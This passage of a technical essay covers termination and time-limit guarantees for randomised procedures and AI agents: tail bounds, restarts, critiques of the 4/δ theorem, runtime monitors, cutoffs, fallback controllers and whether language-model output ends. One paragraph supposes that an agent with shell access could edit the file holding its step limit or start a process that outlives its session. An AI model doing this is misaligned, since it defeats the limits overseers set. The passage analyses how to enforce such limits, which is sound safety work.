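Hoeffding's inequality still overstates the risk considerably, because it uses only the range of possible changes, not how often each one occurs. For short deadlines it can be worse than Markov's inequality. At 50 steps it gives a bound of 78%, compared with 67% from Markov's.

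### What the sharper bound assumes

Huang, Fu and Chatterjee (2018), in *New Approaches for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs*, call a process "difference-bounded" if some fixed number limits the size of every change. Hoeffding's inequality needs such a limit, and is useful only if the limit is small. In a real test suite, one bad edit can stop the program from compiling, which makes every test fail. Suppose an edit could fix one test or break as many as 190, with the number of failing tests still falling by 0.3 per step on average. The inequality would then guarantee a chance of at most one in a million that the procedure is still running only after 2.8 million steps.

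As in the ranking rule, the average fall must be at least 0.3 after every possible history. Steps can depend on earlier ones, because Azuma extended the inequality to that case in 1967. If the average fall is only 0.2, the bound at 200 steps rises from 0.2% to about 11%, and the one-in-a-million deadline moves from 371 steps to 788.

Sometimes the fall is reliable only while some condition holds, as with the stochastic invariants of Chatterjee and colleagues. The probability of breaking the condition must then be added to the bound. For the repair agent that may become confused if 20 tests ever fail at once, that probability was at most 1 in 9,500. The bound at 371 steps is therefore 1 in 9,500 plus 1 in a million, and no later deadline can bring it below 1 in 9,500.

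Huang and colleagues also derive tail bounds for some loops whose measure doesn't fall on average, as long as it never rises on average and keeps moving by some minimum amount. These bounds cover the fair walk but don't give it a usable deadline, because the probability that a walk from 10 is still running falls to one in a million only after about 64 trillion steps.

### Restarting slow runs

Suppose a procedure finishes within 10 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise never finishes, so its average running time is infinite. If the surrounding software stops each run after 10 steps and starts a new one with fresh random draws, each attempt fails with probability 0.1. After six attempts, or 60 steps, the probability that none has finished is 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million. With these restarts, the average running time is at most 10/0.9, or about 11 steps.

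Alt, Guibas and colleagues (1992) studied strategies for converting Las Vegas procedures in this way in *A Method for Obtaining Randomized Algorithms with Small Tail Probabilities*. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) credits them with first showing that time limits can curb very long runs.

A restart discards the run's progress, so it helps only if a run that has already lasted a long time has worse prospects than a new one. The retry loop has the same 0.2 probability of success on every try, so restarting it changes nothing. Restoring the repair agent's original 10 failing tests every 10 steps would raise its average running time from 33 steps to 10,240, because an attempt would succeed only if all 10 edits fixed a test, which has probability 1/1,024.

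### Heavy tails in combinatorial search

Restarts became popular because of findings in combinatorial search, where a program looks for values that satisfy many constraints at once. Such a program typically assigns values one at a time and backtracks, or undoes earlier choices, when it reaches a contradiction. In *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997) reported that the running times of these programs can have "heavy tails", meaning here that the probability of running longer than x shrinks only like a power of x, such as 1/√x. They believed they were the first to find this in a purely computational setting.

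In a longer study, *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) ran a randomised search program 10,000 times on a single puzzle, a partly filled square grid in which every symbol had to appear exactly once in each row and column. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not finished after a million.

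The average number of backtracks on the puzzle did not stabilise as the number of recorded runs grew, because a single very long run could change it substantially. The estimated tails were all heavy enough to imply an infinite average. The average is in fact finite, because a run can last only until the program has searched every possibility, but Gomes and colleagues point out that this limit grows exponentially with the size of the problem and that runs generally do not reach it in practice.

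One suggested explanation is that a few variables are hard to set correctly, and the rest are easy once those are right. If the program makes a bad choice early, it may spend an exponentially long time trying different values for the easy variables in a part of the search space that contains no solution. A new run may well avoid the mistake.

On another grid puzzle, with a budget of 300 backtracks, about 70% of runs failed without restarts. Restarting every 4 backtracks cut this to about 0.01%. The budget allows 75 attempts of 4 backtracks, so each attempt needs only about a 12% chance of success to produce this result.

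The restart time mattered too. On a problem of planning deliveries by truck and aeroplane, the search took an average total of 1,861 backtracks when it restarted every 16 backtracks, 147,816 when it restarted every 4, and 307,550 when it restarted every 128,000.

The same study found that restarts helped only slightly on a block-stacking problem, which showed no sign of a heavy tail. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) reports that restarts slowed every search method tested on the Market Split Problem, a standard hard test case.

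The evidence on local search is less clear. A local search program begins with a complete guess and repeatedly changes parts of it. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tail when they ran one on the delivery problem. *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021) reported experiments that took 80 years of processor time and conjectured that some local search methods do have long tails, although probably of a milder kind whose average is finite. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proved that, under mild conditions, restarts shorten the average running time when the tail is long. But the gain can be modest. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) measured an average speedup of about 1.4 times for one local search program, with restart times chosen from the recorded runs.

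### When nobody knows the best restart time

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed in 1993 that if the distribution of running times is known, the lowest average comes from restarting after one fixed time. For an unknown distribution, they proposed a sequence of time limits:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each run's time limit is a power of two, and each time two runs of the same length have failed, the next run is twice as long. According to *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023), this sequence has an average running time of order ℓ log ℓ, where ℓ is the lowest average achievable by restarting with full knowledge of the running-time distribution.

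The logarithm can make a deadline much harder to meet. The procedure that finishes within 10 steps with probability 0.9 has that full probability only in runs of 16 steps or more. The sequence reaches the tenth step of its sixth such run at step 362, so it needs 362 steps to guarantee that the chance of not finishing is at most one in a million, whereas restarting every 10 steps needed 60. The sequence can also be slower than never restarting. If a procedure always takes exactly 100 steps, the sequence uses 896 steps on runs that are too short before its first run of 128, and the procedure finishes at step 996.

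Gomes and colleagues found that the sequence often converged too slowly in practice. They also note that the analysis of the sequence assumes unlimited time, and that a time constraint requires more sophisticated strategies. A team with a deadline should choose the restart time that makes finishing by the deadline most likely, which may differ from the one that gives the lowest average running time.

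### Tasks that no restart can finish

The one-in-a-million figure came from raising 0.1 to the sixth power. This is correct only if every attempt at the given task has a 0.9 chance of success, whatever happened on earlier attempts. A model that succeeds on 90% of first attempts across many tasks may not meet this condition.

The model may be unable to complete some tasks, like the agent described earlier, which always failed on the same 5 tasks in 100. If 5% of tasks are like this, restarting cannot bring the unfinished share below 5%, which is 50,000 times the calculated one in a million.

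The same problem arises in a milder form when no task is impossible. Suppose the success rates of different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that half of all first attempts succeed. Ten attempts then leave 1/11 of the tasks unfinished, or about 9%, compared with 0.1% if every task had a success rate of 0.5. In general, k attempts leave 1/(k + 1) of the tasks unfinished. The average number of attempts across all tasks is infinite, even though the average for any single task with a success rate above zero is finite.

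Restarts cannot remove this heavy tail because it comes from differences between tasks. Gomes and colleagues emphasised repeated runs on the same problem to separate variation between runs from variation between problems. Their restarts worked because a search program that had failed on a problem could easily succeed on the same problem with new random draws.

Repeated attempts by one model share its training, and usually the same instructions, tools and checker. If the instructions are ambiguous, the model may misread them the same way each time. If a tool lacks access to a file that the task requires, every attempt will fail. Restarting helps when a run fails because of an unlucky early choice, but these other failures require fixing the cause, for example by clarifying the instructions or giving the tool access to the file.

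Using a different model may also help. Gomes and colleagues report good results from running a "portfolio" of different search methods on the same problem. With language models, the benefit depends on whether they fail on different tasks, and a second model with similar training may fail on many of the same ones.

### The 4/δ theorem

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, offer a guarantee for a language model that works with a formal verifier, which is a program that checks by mathematical proof whether software meets its specification. Their model of the process has four stages:

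1. The language model writes code or a specification.
2. The result has to compile.
3. The system looks for loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time the program goes round a loop.
4. An automated solver tries to prove that the program is correct.

Each attempt passes the current stage with a fixed probability δ. If it fails, the system tries the same stage again.

Let m be the average number of attempts at one stage. Every stage takes at least one attempt, and with probability 1 − δ that attempt fails and the stage starts again from the same position. So m = 1 + (1 − δ)m, which gives m = 1/δ. Four stages take 4/δ attempts on average, which is 8 if δ is 0.5 and 40 if δ is 0.1. The ranking rule gives the same answer, because the number of stages left starts at 4 and falls by δ on average at each attempt.

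Under these assumptions the average is right. But Dantas and colleagues also call 4/δ a "worst-case ceiling" and a "hard limit on computational costs", and it is neither. With δ = 0.1, about 42% of runs need more than 40 attempts. A run is still going after k attempts if at most three of them succeeded, which has probability

P(T > k) = (1 − δ)<sup>k</sup> + kδ(1 − δ)<sup>k−1</sup> + [k(k − 1)/2]δ²(1 − δ)<sup>k−2</sup> + [k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6]δ³(1 − δ)<sup>k−3</sup>.

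With δ = 0.1, this falls below one in a million at 205 attempts, about five times the average.

The theorem includes a simpler tail bound, α(1 − δ)<sup>k</sup> for a constant α, but this bound is wrong. The last term in the exact formula contains a factor that grows like k³, so no constant α is large enough for every k. When δ is 0.1, the bound with the α specified in the proof implies that at most about 0.15% of runs need more than 97 attempts, but about 1% did in the paper's simulation.

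The experiments consisted of 90,000 simulated runs, 10,000 for each value of δ from 0.1 to 0.9. In each run, a program added up four random numbers drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes. Every run finished, and the averages closely matched the formula, at 39.9 for δ = 0.1 and 4.44 for δ = 0.9. All the runs together took about a tenth of a second of computing time. They involved no language model or verifier, so they confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence that real systems behave this way. Dantas and colleagues describe validation with real models as future work.

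The theorem's relevance to a real system therefore depends on whether δ is constant and above zero. Dantas and colleagues list success rates between 0.36 and 0.88 from earlier studies as typical values. One of these, 0.657, is the share of theorems that two tools, Baldur and Thor, proved in combination. If every theorem had a 0.657 chance at every attempt, four stages would take 6.1 attempts on average. The measured success rate would be the same if the system could always prove 65.7% of the theorems and never the rest, but then 34% of runs would never end.

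Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that δ may drift during a run, for example as the model's context fills up, and say that their constant represents "average effective capability". But using the average δ underestimates the running time, because difficult tasks add more time than easy ones save. If δ is 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.1 on the other half, its average is 0.5, and the formula gives 8 attempts. The true average number of attempts is (4.4 + 40)/2, or about 22.

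The proof also requires that δ never fall below some fixed positive number. It is not enough for the chance of success to be above zero at every attempt. Suppose the chance at a stage is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. About 29% of runs will never pass that stage. If all four stages behave like this, about 74% of runs will never finish.

Another difficulty is that the model allows the system to repeat a stage but never to return to an earlier one. If the code from the first stage compiles but violates the specification, no proof of correctness exists, so the chance of passing the last stage is zero however capable the language model is. A real system would have to go back and revise the code, and the formula does not count the attempts this would take.

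To deal with drift, Dantas and colleagues propose monitoring the recent success rate and, if it drops below 0.3, clearing the model's context or raising its sampling temperature. This could help if the model has become stuck on its own earlier mistakes, but it will not help if the task is impossible.

The argument can be repaired by showing that, on a defined set of tasks, every attempt passes its stage with probability at least 0.3, regardless of what happened before. By the exact formula with δ = 0.3, at most 0.9% of runs on those tasks then need more than 30 attempts. If the system cannot complete another 5% of tasks, up to 5.9% of all runs could still be unfinished after 30 attempts. Doubling the limit to 60 attempts would reduce this only to about 5%.

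## Setting a time limit and deciding what happens when it is reached

A tail bound limits how often runs overrun a deadline, but a cutoff is needed to end the runs that do. A Las Vegas procedure with a cutoff sometimes gives no answer. For the repair agent, a cutoff at 200 steps leaves tests still failing in about 1 run in 800,000, and a cutoff at 50 steps leaves them failing in about 12% of runs. Whoever sets the limit has to decide what to count, what will enforce the limit, and what happens to the unfinished work.

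### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch another program's steps and halt the program just before it violates a rule. Such a monitor has information only about the steps taken so far. It must be able to recognise every violation after finitely many steps, and it cannot let the program break a rule on the chance that later steps will make up for it. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

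So a monitor of this kind can enforce a limit of 200 steps by halting the agent before step 201, but it cannot enforce the requirement that the agent eventually stop, which is a liveness property.

The monitor cannot make the agent finish the repair before the cutoff. Schneider gives the example of a service provider whose customer has paid. A monitor can stop the provider from doing anything except serving that customer, but the provider can still do nothing. Similarly, a cutoff guarantees that the repair agent stops within 200 steps, but it does not change the probability that the agent repairs the program in that time.

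For some rules, a monitor can warn the program and let it try a different step instead of halting it. Schneider points out that this does not work for a limit on the number of steps, since any further step breaks the limit. Telling a language model that it has used up its budget is only a warning, so something else has to stop the run at the limit. A warning may be useful earlier, such as 20 steps before the limit, when the model still has time to save its work.

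### Choosing what to count

A monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it cannot enforce all of them, and limits on elapsed time are the standard exception. Schneider considers the rule that nobody may have to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Any violation happens at an identifiable moment, so this is a safety property. But a monitor cannot prevent the violation, because time keeps passing after it halts the program. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because halting the program also stops the count.

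*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. It compares two rules. The first forbids logging in for three units of time after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by counting ticks and blocking logins until enough have passed. The second requires a delivery within three units of every request. No monitor can enforce this rule, because if no delivery has happened when time runs out, there is nothing left to block.

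A monitor can guarantee that an agent makes no tool calls after 60 seconds. Guaranteeing that the user has an answer by then requires another component that is certain to produce one within a known time.

| What the limit counts | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The amount of text the model generates | Seconds, and everything the tools do |
| Model calls | The number of rounds | The length of each round |
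| Seconds | How long the agent can go on acting | Whether there is an answer by then |
| Money | The spending that the agent can commit | Charges from work that is still running |
| Irreversible effects | The number of payments, deletions or messages | How long the agent runs without causing any |

A token limit does not cap the running time, because generation speed varies. A model that produces 50 tokens a second takes 200 seconds to write 10,000 tokens. If an overloaded server slows it to 5 tokens a second, the same output takes 2,000 seconds, plus any time the request spends in a queue before generation starts.

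The effect of a limit on calls depends on which calls count. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) tested a filter that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks calls that might lead to irreversible harm. They ended each run after 10 executed calls, not counting blocked ones. The filter let the language models try again after a blocked call but halted the run at the fourth blocked call in a row. Each executed call could therefore follow three blocked ones, so a limit of 10 executed calls allowed up to 40 proposed ones.

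Limits on irreversible effects relate most directly to harm. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of an assistant that may not transfer more than a fixed total to any recipient in a day. A filter can enforce this limit with one counter per recipient per day, if it has a trustworthy clock. It must check the counter before each transfer because it cannot undo a transfer.

A system can have a limit of each kind. Schneider shows that several monitors on the same program together enforce all of their rules, so the run ends as soon as it reaches any one limit.

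A limit on steps guarantees a limit on running time only if each step has a time limit too. If the harness ends every step of the repair agent after at most 15 seconds, 200 steps take at most 3,000 seconds. But the time limit can change how likely each outcome of a step is. Suppose one step in ten runs out of time and changes nothing, whatever it would otherwise have done. The number of failing tests then falls by an average of 0.27 per step instead of 0.3, and the average running time rises from 33 steps to 37. The tail bound used to choose the cutoff must therefore be calculated for the agent with its time limits in place.

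### Where to enforce the limit

An instruction in the prompt to stop after 200 steps does not enforce that limit. Schneider's monitor has to observe every relevant step, and the program it monitors must not be able to alter the monitor's records. An agent that can run shell commands on the same machine as its harness may be able to edit the file that holds the limit, or start a second process that continues after the first one ends.

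A counter inside the agent loop also cannot end a tool call that never returns. The counter goes up only between calls, so the count stops rising and the harness waits for ever. A timer in a separate process can end the wait if it has permission to kill the call.

The timer can fail too, or the whole machine can pause. For such cases, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, suggest a lease, a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. If an agent's database password expires after 60 seconds unless the harness renews it, the agent loses access within a minute of the harness crashing. The database enforces this limit, so it holds even when everything on the agent's side has failed.

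### Starting a shutdown and finishing it

Stopping an agent may not stop the work it has started. Computers it has rented add to the bill until they are shut down, and a refund it has issued takes time to reach the customer. A claim that the system "stops by noon" could mean that the shutdown begins by noon or that it is complete by then.

Ciliberto and colleagues' main proposal is a way to hold an agent to a formal contract. The parties write clauses that must be true at every moment, such as a budget and a deadline. With each tool call, the agent must submit a proof that the call will keep to the clauses, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. Between calls, the Airlock runs its own control routine, which closes the contract when waiting any longer could break the deadline. In their running example, a travel agency's agent has 30 days to book a trip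 and obtain a visa. If the agent proves that it has done both, the Airlock pays the agency 300 euros, which is called settlement. If time runs out, the Airlock terminates the contract and refunds the money.

Ciliberto and colleagues' theorem about deadlines states that if such a contract starts, "either settlement or termination is initiated" by the deadline. The clauses do not allow the contract to be open after the deadline, and only the settlement and termination routines can close it, so one of them must have started by then. The theorem holds for any agent, including a malicious one. The customer may still not have the refund, because, as Ciliberto and colleagues state, the authority to order a payment does not guarantee that the payment service will complete it.

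The theorem also relies on a description of each tool that covers everything the tool can do, including how long it takes. If a call might never return, a correct description has to allow for the deadline passing while the call runs. The agent then cannot prove that the call keeps to the contract, and the Airlock refuses to run it. If the description wrongly gives 30 seconds for a call that can hang, the agent can prove the call acceptable, and the Airlock will wait past the deadline if it hangs. Somebody therefore has to supply a hard time bound for each tool. Ciliberto and colleagues have published machine-checked proofs, but they leave for later work the question of whether agents can produce the required proofs quickly enough on real tasks.

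An appendix to the paper shows how to guarantee that the shutdown also finishes in time. A company lets an agent run jobs on rented computers under a contract that always reserves enough money and time to stop them. Suppose the budget is $100, the deadline is 60 minutes, the jobs cost up to $2 a minute, and stopping them takes up to 5 minutes. The reserve must then always be at least $10 and 5 minutes. If the control routine checks once a minute, it can wait until the next check only if at least $12 and 6 minutes are left.

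The routine therefore stops the jobs but leaves the contract open once the bill passes $88. After 54 minutes, it stops the jobs and closes the contract. In the worst case, the bill is exactly $88 at one check, so the jobs keep running, and it reaches $90 at the next check and $100 when the last job ends. The agent cannot spend the reserve either. For example, with the bill at $85, the Airlock would block extra jobs that doubled the cost to $4 a minute, because stopping them could take the total to $105.

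### Stopping halfway through an action

Suppose the repair agent is renaming a function that appears in 12 files, and the cutoff comes after 7. The program no longer compiles, so every test fails, and the program is worse than before the agent started. For files, a simple remedy is to have the agent work on a copy and have the harness replace the original in a single operation once all the tests pass. If the cutoff comes before then, only the copy is lost.

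Actions in the outside world are harder to undo. Ray considers the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A filter that decides on each action before it happens cannot enforce this rule. It cannot retract a payment it has allowed, and if it blocks the payment, it may be stopping an agent that would have sent the confirmation. A cutoff between the payment and the confirmation leaves the payment permanently unconfirmed. In Ray's model, doing nothing never breaks a safety property, but the model leaves out the delays and repeated attempts that a blocked action can cause.

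When a cutoff comes during a call, it may be unclear whether the call took effect. Ciliberto and colleagues note that a query timing out does not show that the record is missing. Similarly, a bank that has not replied to an agent after 30 seconds may still have made the payment. If the fallback sends the payment again, the supplier may receive it twice. The payment system that Ciliberto and colleagues describe records each instruction before sending it and counts the largest possible charge against the budget from then on. Charges that arrive after the contract has closed therefore stay within the budget, as long as the payment provider keeps to its limits.

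To stop the agent safely, the harness therefore has to identify the points where stopping does no harm and reserve enough time to reach the next one. If the longest action that must not be interrupted takes 20 seconds, the harness must not start any such action in the last 20 seconds before the cutoff.

Baheri and Wei's model includes an action called HALT, which hands control to a human. They assume that HALT leads to a safe state from any state in which no harm has happened yet. With their filter in place, seven controllers, six of them based on language models, caused no harm in 1,050 runs on a simulated file system. This result supports the filter's choice of which calls to block, but it does not test the assumption about HALT, which was true by construction. A safety case for a vehicle in traffic or a pump delivering a drug would have to justify this assumption.

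The experiment also shows that stopping safely does not guarantee completing the task. At a sampling temperature of 0, the smallest language model began every run with a forbidden command and always halted safely, but it never completed the task. Baheri and Wei use the phrase "safe and useless" for a filter that permits only HALT.

### Procedures that can be interrupted

Some procedures have a usable answer almost from the start, so a cutoff only lowers the quality of the answer. An anytime algorithm gives better answers the longer it runs, and there are two kinds. An interruptible algorithm can stop at any moment and return the best answer it has found. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance and may have no answer if it stops early. For example, a route planner might divide the map into squares, choose their size to suit the time allowed, and have no route until it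 has processed every square.

Running a contract algorithm repeatedly, with longer and longer time limits, turns it into an interruptible one. Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, proposed limits that double each time, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. The system keeps the last completed answer and returns it when interrupted. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes. The 64-second run would end at second 127, so a system interrupted at second 126 has only the answer from the 32-second run. With advance notice, the algorithm could have used all 126 seconds for a single run, almost four times as long.

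The same calculation works at every stage. While the run of length 2<sup>k+1</sup> is in progress, the total time is less than 2<sup>k+2</sup>, and the last completed run had length 2<sup>k</sup>. The completed run is always at least a quarter as long as the elapsed time. Zilberstein et al. (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, worked out the best sequences of runs and found that none can improve on the factor of four on a single processor. A team that knows its deadline in advance can avoid this loss by using a single run that lasts until the deadline.

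The repair agent is interruptible only if a partial repair is useful. If it is stopped after 20 steps, about 4 tests still fail on average, and a program with 4 failing tests may be no more usable than one with 10.

Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use to choose their moves, can be stopped at any time and still return the best move it has found so far. It simulates many possible continuations of the game, trying moves that have done well more often. For UCT, a widely used version, Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that the probability of choosing a wrong move tends to zero as the number of simulations grows. But in 2007 Coquelin and Munos showed that this convergence can be extremely slow.

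A proof that UCT converges is no evidence that the move available at the cutoff is a good one. UCT rarely tries moves that look bad, and the best line of play may begin with several of them. The number of times it tries such a move grows only like the logarithm of the number of simulations. Suppose for simplicity that a bad-looking move gets ln N tries in N simulations. Trying it 10 times then takes e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, simulations. If the next move in the best line also looks bad, trying that one 10 times takes about 22,000 tries of the first move, and therefore about e<sup>22,000</sup> simulations, a number with more than 9,500 digits.

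Sampling-based motion planning has a guarantee that is more useful at a cutoff. The planner picks random positions for the robot, throws away those that collide with an obstacle, and joins neighbouring positions until it has a path from start to goal. Suppose a path exists with some clearance all along it. It is then possible to place a chain of m small regions along this path such that the planner succeeds once it has at least one sample in each. If every sample lands in any given region with probability at least p, the probability of having found no path after n samples is at most

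m(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

With 20 regions and p = 0.001, this is about 0.09% after 10,000 samples and 4 in 100 million after 20,000.

If no path exists, the planner keeps sampling until the cutoff and cannot report that there is none. After 10,000 samples without success, one can conclude only that if a path with that much clearance existed, the planner would have found one with more than 99.9% probability. Narrower gaps are much harder to rule out. For a robot arm with six joints, regions half as wide in every direction are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 times less likely to receive a sample. The bound after 10,000 samples is then above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

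### A simpler controller to fall back on

A moving vehicle still needs to be controlled when time runs out, so its software cannot just halt. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, provides a fallback controller. A main controller, which may be too complicated to verify, normally runs the system. The fallback is much simpler and performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states. A switching rule monitors the system and hands control to the fallback before the system leaves that set. Engineers must also verify the switching rule, but not the main controller.

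The switching rule must leave enough time for the fallback. Suppose a warehouse vehicle is travelling at 5 metres a second towards an obstacle 20 metres away, while a randomised planner looks for a way round it. The fallback is to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, which stops the vehicle in 2 seconds over 5 metres. The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and handing over takes up to 0.2 seconds, so the vehicle can travel another 1.5 metres before it starts to brake. The monitor must therefore hand over at the first check that finds less than 6.5 metres left, which gives the planner 13.5 metres, or 2.7 seconds.

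This calculation assumes that the speed stays constant until the brakes come on. If the unverified controller also works the accelerator, the rule has to allow for the most the controller could accelerate the vehicle in the last 0.3 seconds. At 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle would cover 1.6 metres in that time and reach 5.6 metres per second. Braking would then take 6.3 metres, so the monitor has to hand over at 7.9 metres, which leaves the planner 2.4 seconds. A wet floor that halves the braking force would have a larger effect.

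With the fallback in place, the collision risk no longer depends on the planner's running time. If the planner misses its cutoff on 1% of approaches, the vehicle makes an emergency stop on those approaches. The tail bound now predicts how often these stops happen, and the safety argument depends on hard bounds for the monitor, the handover and the brakes. Measured execution times can support these bounds but do not prove them. However, frequent emergency stops may themselves be a hazard if another vehicle is close behind.

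The repair agent can have the same kind of fallback. Suppose the program has to be working again within an hour, and restoring the previous release takes at most 5 minutes. That leaves 55 minutes for the agent, enough for 220 steps of at most 15 seconds each, so a cutoff at 200 steps fits with 5 minutes to spare. If each step could take a minute, only 55 steps would fit, and the harness would have to restore the previous release in about 8% of runs.

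The fallback must not depend on whatever made the main procedure fail. For example, if the agent has filled the disk, the harness may be unable to restore anything. Handing over to a person, as Baheri and Wei do, meets a deadline only if the person is available and can understand the situation in the time left.

### The price of a worst-case guarantee

A fallback that always works usually costs more than a successful run of the main procedure. Switching to it early wastes money if the main procedure was about to finish, and switching late means paying for both. This is the same problem as deciding whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how many days one will ski.

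Suppose each step of an agent costs $1, and an engineer will do the whole job for $100 however far the agent has got. If we knew how many steps the agent needed, we would use it for jobs under 100 steps and call the engineer immediately for longer ones. If we don't know, we can let the agent run for 100 steps and call the engineer if it hasn't finished, which never costs more than twice the best choice. No other fixed switching point has a better guarantee, because the agent might have finished on the next step. Switching after s steps costs s + 100 dollars in total, which is at least twice the smaller of s and 100.

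A prediction of how many steps the agent needs can reduce the usual cost. In 2018, Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar gave a rule with an adjustable number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the prediction. If the prediction is 100 steps or more, the rule calls the engineer after 100λ steps. If it is fewer than 100, the rule lets the agent run for up to 100/λ steps. If the prediction is right about whether the agent needs at least 100 steps, the cost is at most 1 + λ times the best possible. However wrong the prediction, the cost is at most 1 + 1/λ times the best possible.

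With λ = 0.5, the two switching points are 50 and 200 steps:

| Prediction | Steps the agent would need | What happens | Cost | Best possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 300 | engineer after 50 steps | $150 | $100 | 1.5 |
| 100 or more | 51 | engineer after 50 steps | $150 | $51 | 2.9 |
| Fewer than 100 | 80 | agent finishes | $80 | $80 | 1 |
| Fewer than 100 | 300 | engineer after 200 steps | $300 | $100 | 3 |

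A user who ignores the prediction has a guarantee of 2 in every case. Setting λ to 0.5 improves this to 1.5 when the prediction is right and weakens it to 3 when it is wrong. With λ = 0.1, the guarantees are 1.1 and 11.

How far to trust the prediction depends on how often it is right. If it is right 90% of the time, the average ratio is at most 0.9(1 + λ) + 0.1(1 + 1/λ). This bound is smallest at λ = 1/3, where it is 1.6 and the worst-case ratio is 4. Raising λ to 0.5 increases the average bound only slightly, to 1.65, and lowers the worst case to 3. At λ = 0.1 the average bound is 2.09, which is worse than ignoring the prediction.

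The 90% has to come from measurements on the tasks in question, and it can change when the tasks do. The worst-case ratio doesn't depend on such measurements because it holds for every prediction, even one an adversary chose. But it limits only the cost, and a small λ can keep the agent running for a long time. If the deadline allows at most 220 steps before the fallback has to start, 100/λ cannot exceed 220, so λ has to be at least 0.46.

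## Whether a language model's output comes to an end

A language model's answer ends when the software draws the end-of-text marker (the end token) or reaches a length limit. The probability of drawing the end token changes from step to step because it depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

Nearly all current language models would stop with probability 1 if the software sampled from the whole vocabulary. But this guarantee doesn't limit the length of an answer, and much software discards the less likely tokens, which can include the end token. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, sometimes repeat themselves until they reach a token limit.

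### A small chance of stopping at every token

A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called its internal state, and uses this to give each token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so no token has a probability of exactly zero.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, considered models whose internal state stays bounded however long the text becomes. The token scores are then bounded too, so the end token's probability never falls below some positive number ξ. The probability that the text is still going after t tokens is at most (1 − ξ)<sup>t</sup>, which shrinks to zero as t grows. Such a model therefore stops almost surely, and the average length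 of its output is at most 1/ξ.

If ξ is one in a million, the average answer could be as long as a million tokens, which would take five and a half hours to generate at 50 tokens a second. The upper bound on the probability that the model is still running is 99.9% after 1,000 tokens and falls to one in a million only after 13.8 million tokens, or more than three days.

The proof shows that ξ exists, but ξ may be very small. Suppose all scores lie between −10 and 10 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The end token's probability could then be as low as about e<sup>−20</sup>/50,000, or 4 in 100 trillion, which gives a bound of 24 trillion tokens on the average length. At 50 tokens a second, that is about 15,000 years. Real answers are far shorter because training makes the end token likely where a text should end, but the proof does not use this.

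### Tight language models

A model does not need a fixed minimum such as ξ in order to stop. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, call a model "tight" if endless texts have a total probability of zero. For each position, take the probability that the end token comes there given that it has not come earlier, averaged over everything the model might have written by then. The model is tight if and only if one of these probabilities is 1 or their sum is infinite.

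In one of their examples, the end token has a probability of 50% at the first draw, 27% at the second, 12% at the third, and so on, falling almost exponentially. The end token is always possible, but the sum of these probabilities is finite, and the text ends with a probability of only about 70%. In another example, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum is infinite, so the model is tight, but the chance that the text is still going after n tokens is 1/(n + 1), so the average length is infinite, as it is for the fair random walk.

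Du and colleagues proved that every Transformer with a fixed number of layers and a softmax output is tight, meaning that its output ends with probability 1. Most current language models are Transformers. Their layers combine information from earlier tokens by taking weighted averages, and an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. The internal state therefore stays within limits that depend only on the layers, however long the text becomes. The proof does not apply to models that replace softmax with a formula that can give a token zero probability.

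### How decoding can exclude the end token

The software's rule for choosing the next token is called a decoding method. Four common ones ignore some of the tokens:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. This is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.
- Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens.
- Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold.
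- Beam search keeps a few of the most probable partial texts, extends each by one token, and again keeps only the most probable.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two words and an end token, with probabilities of 60%, 38% and 2% at every step. Sampling from all three gives texts of 50 tokens on average. Greedy decoding repeats the first word for ever. Top-k sampling with k = 2 and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 95% draw only from the two words, so they never stop either. Beam search that keeps two partial texts also runs for ever, because two unfinished texts are always more probable than any text that has just ended.

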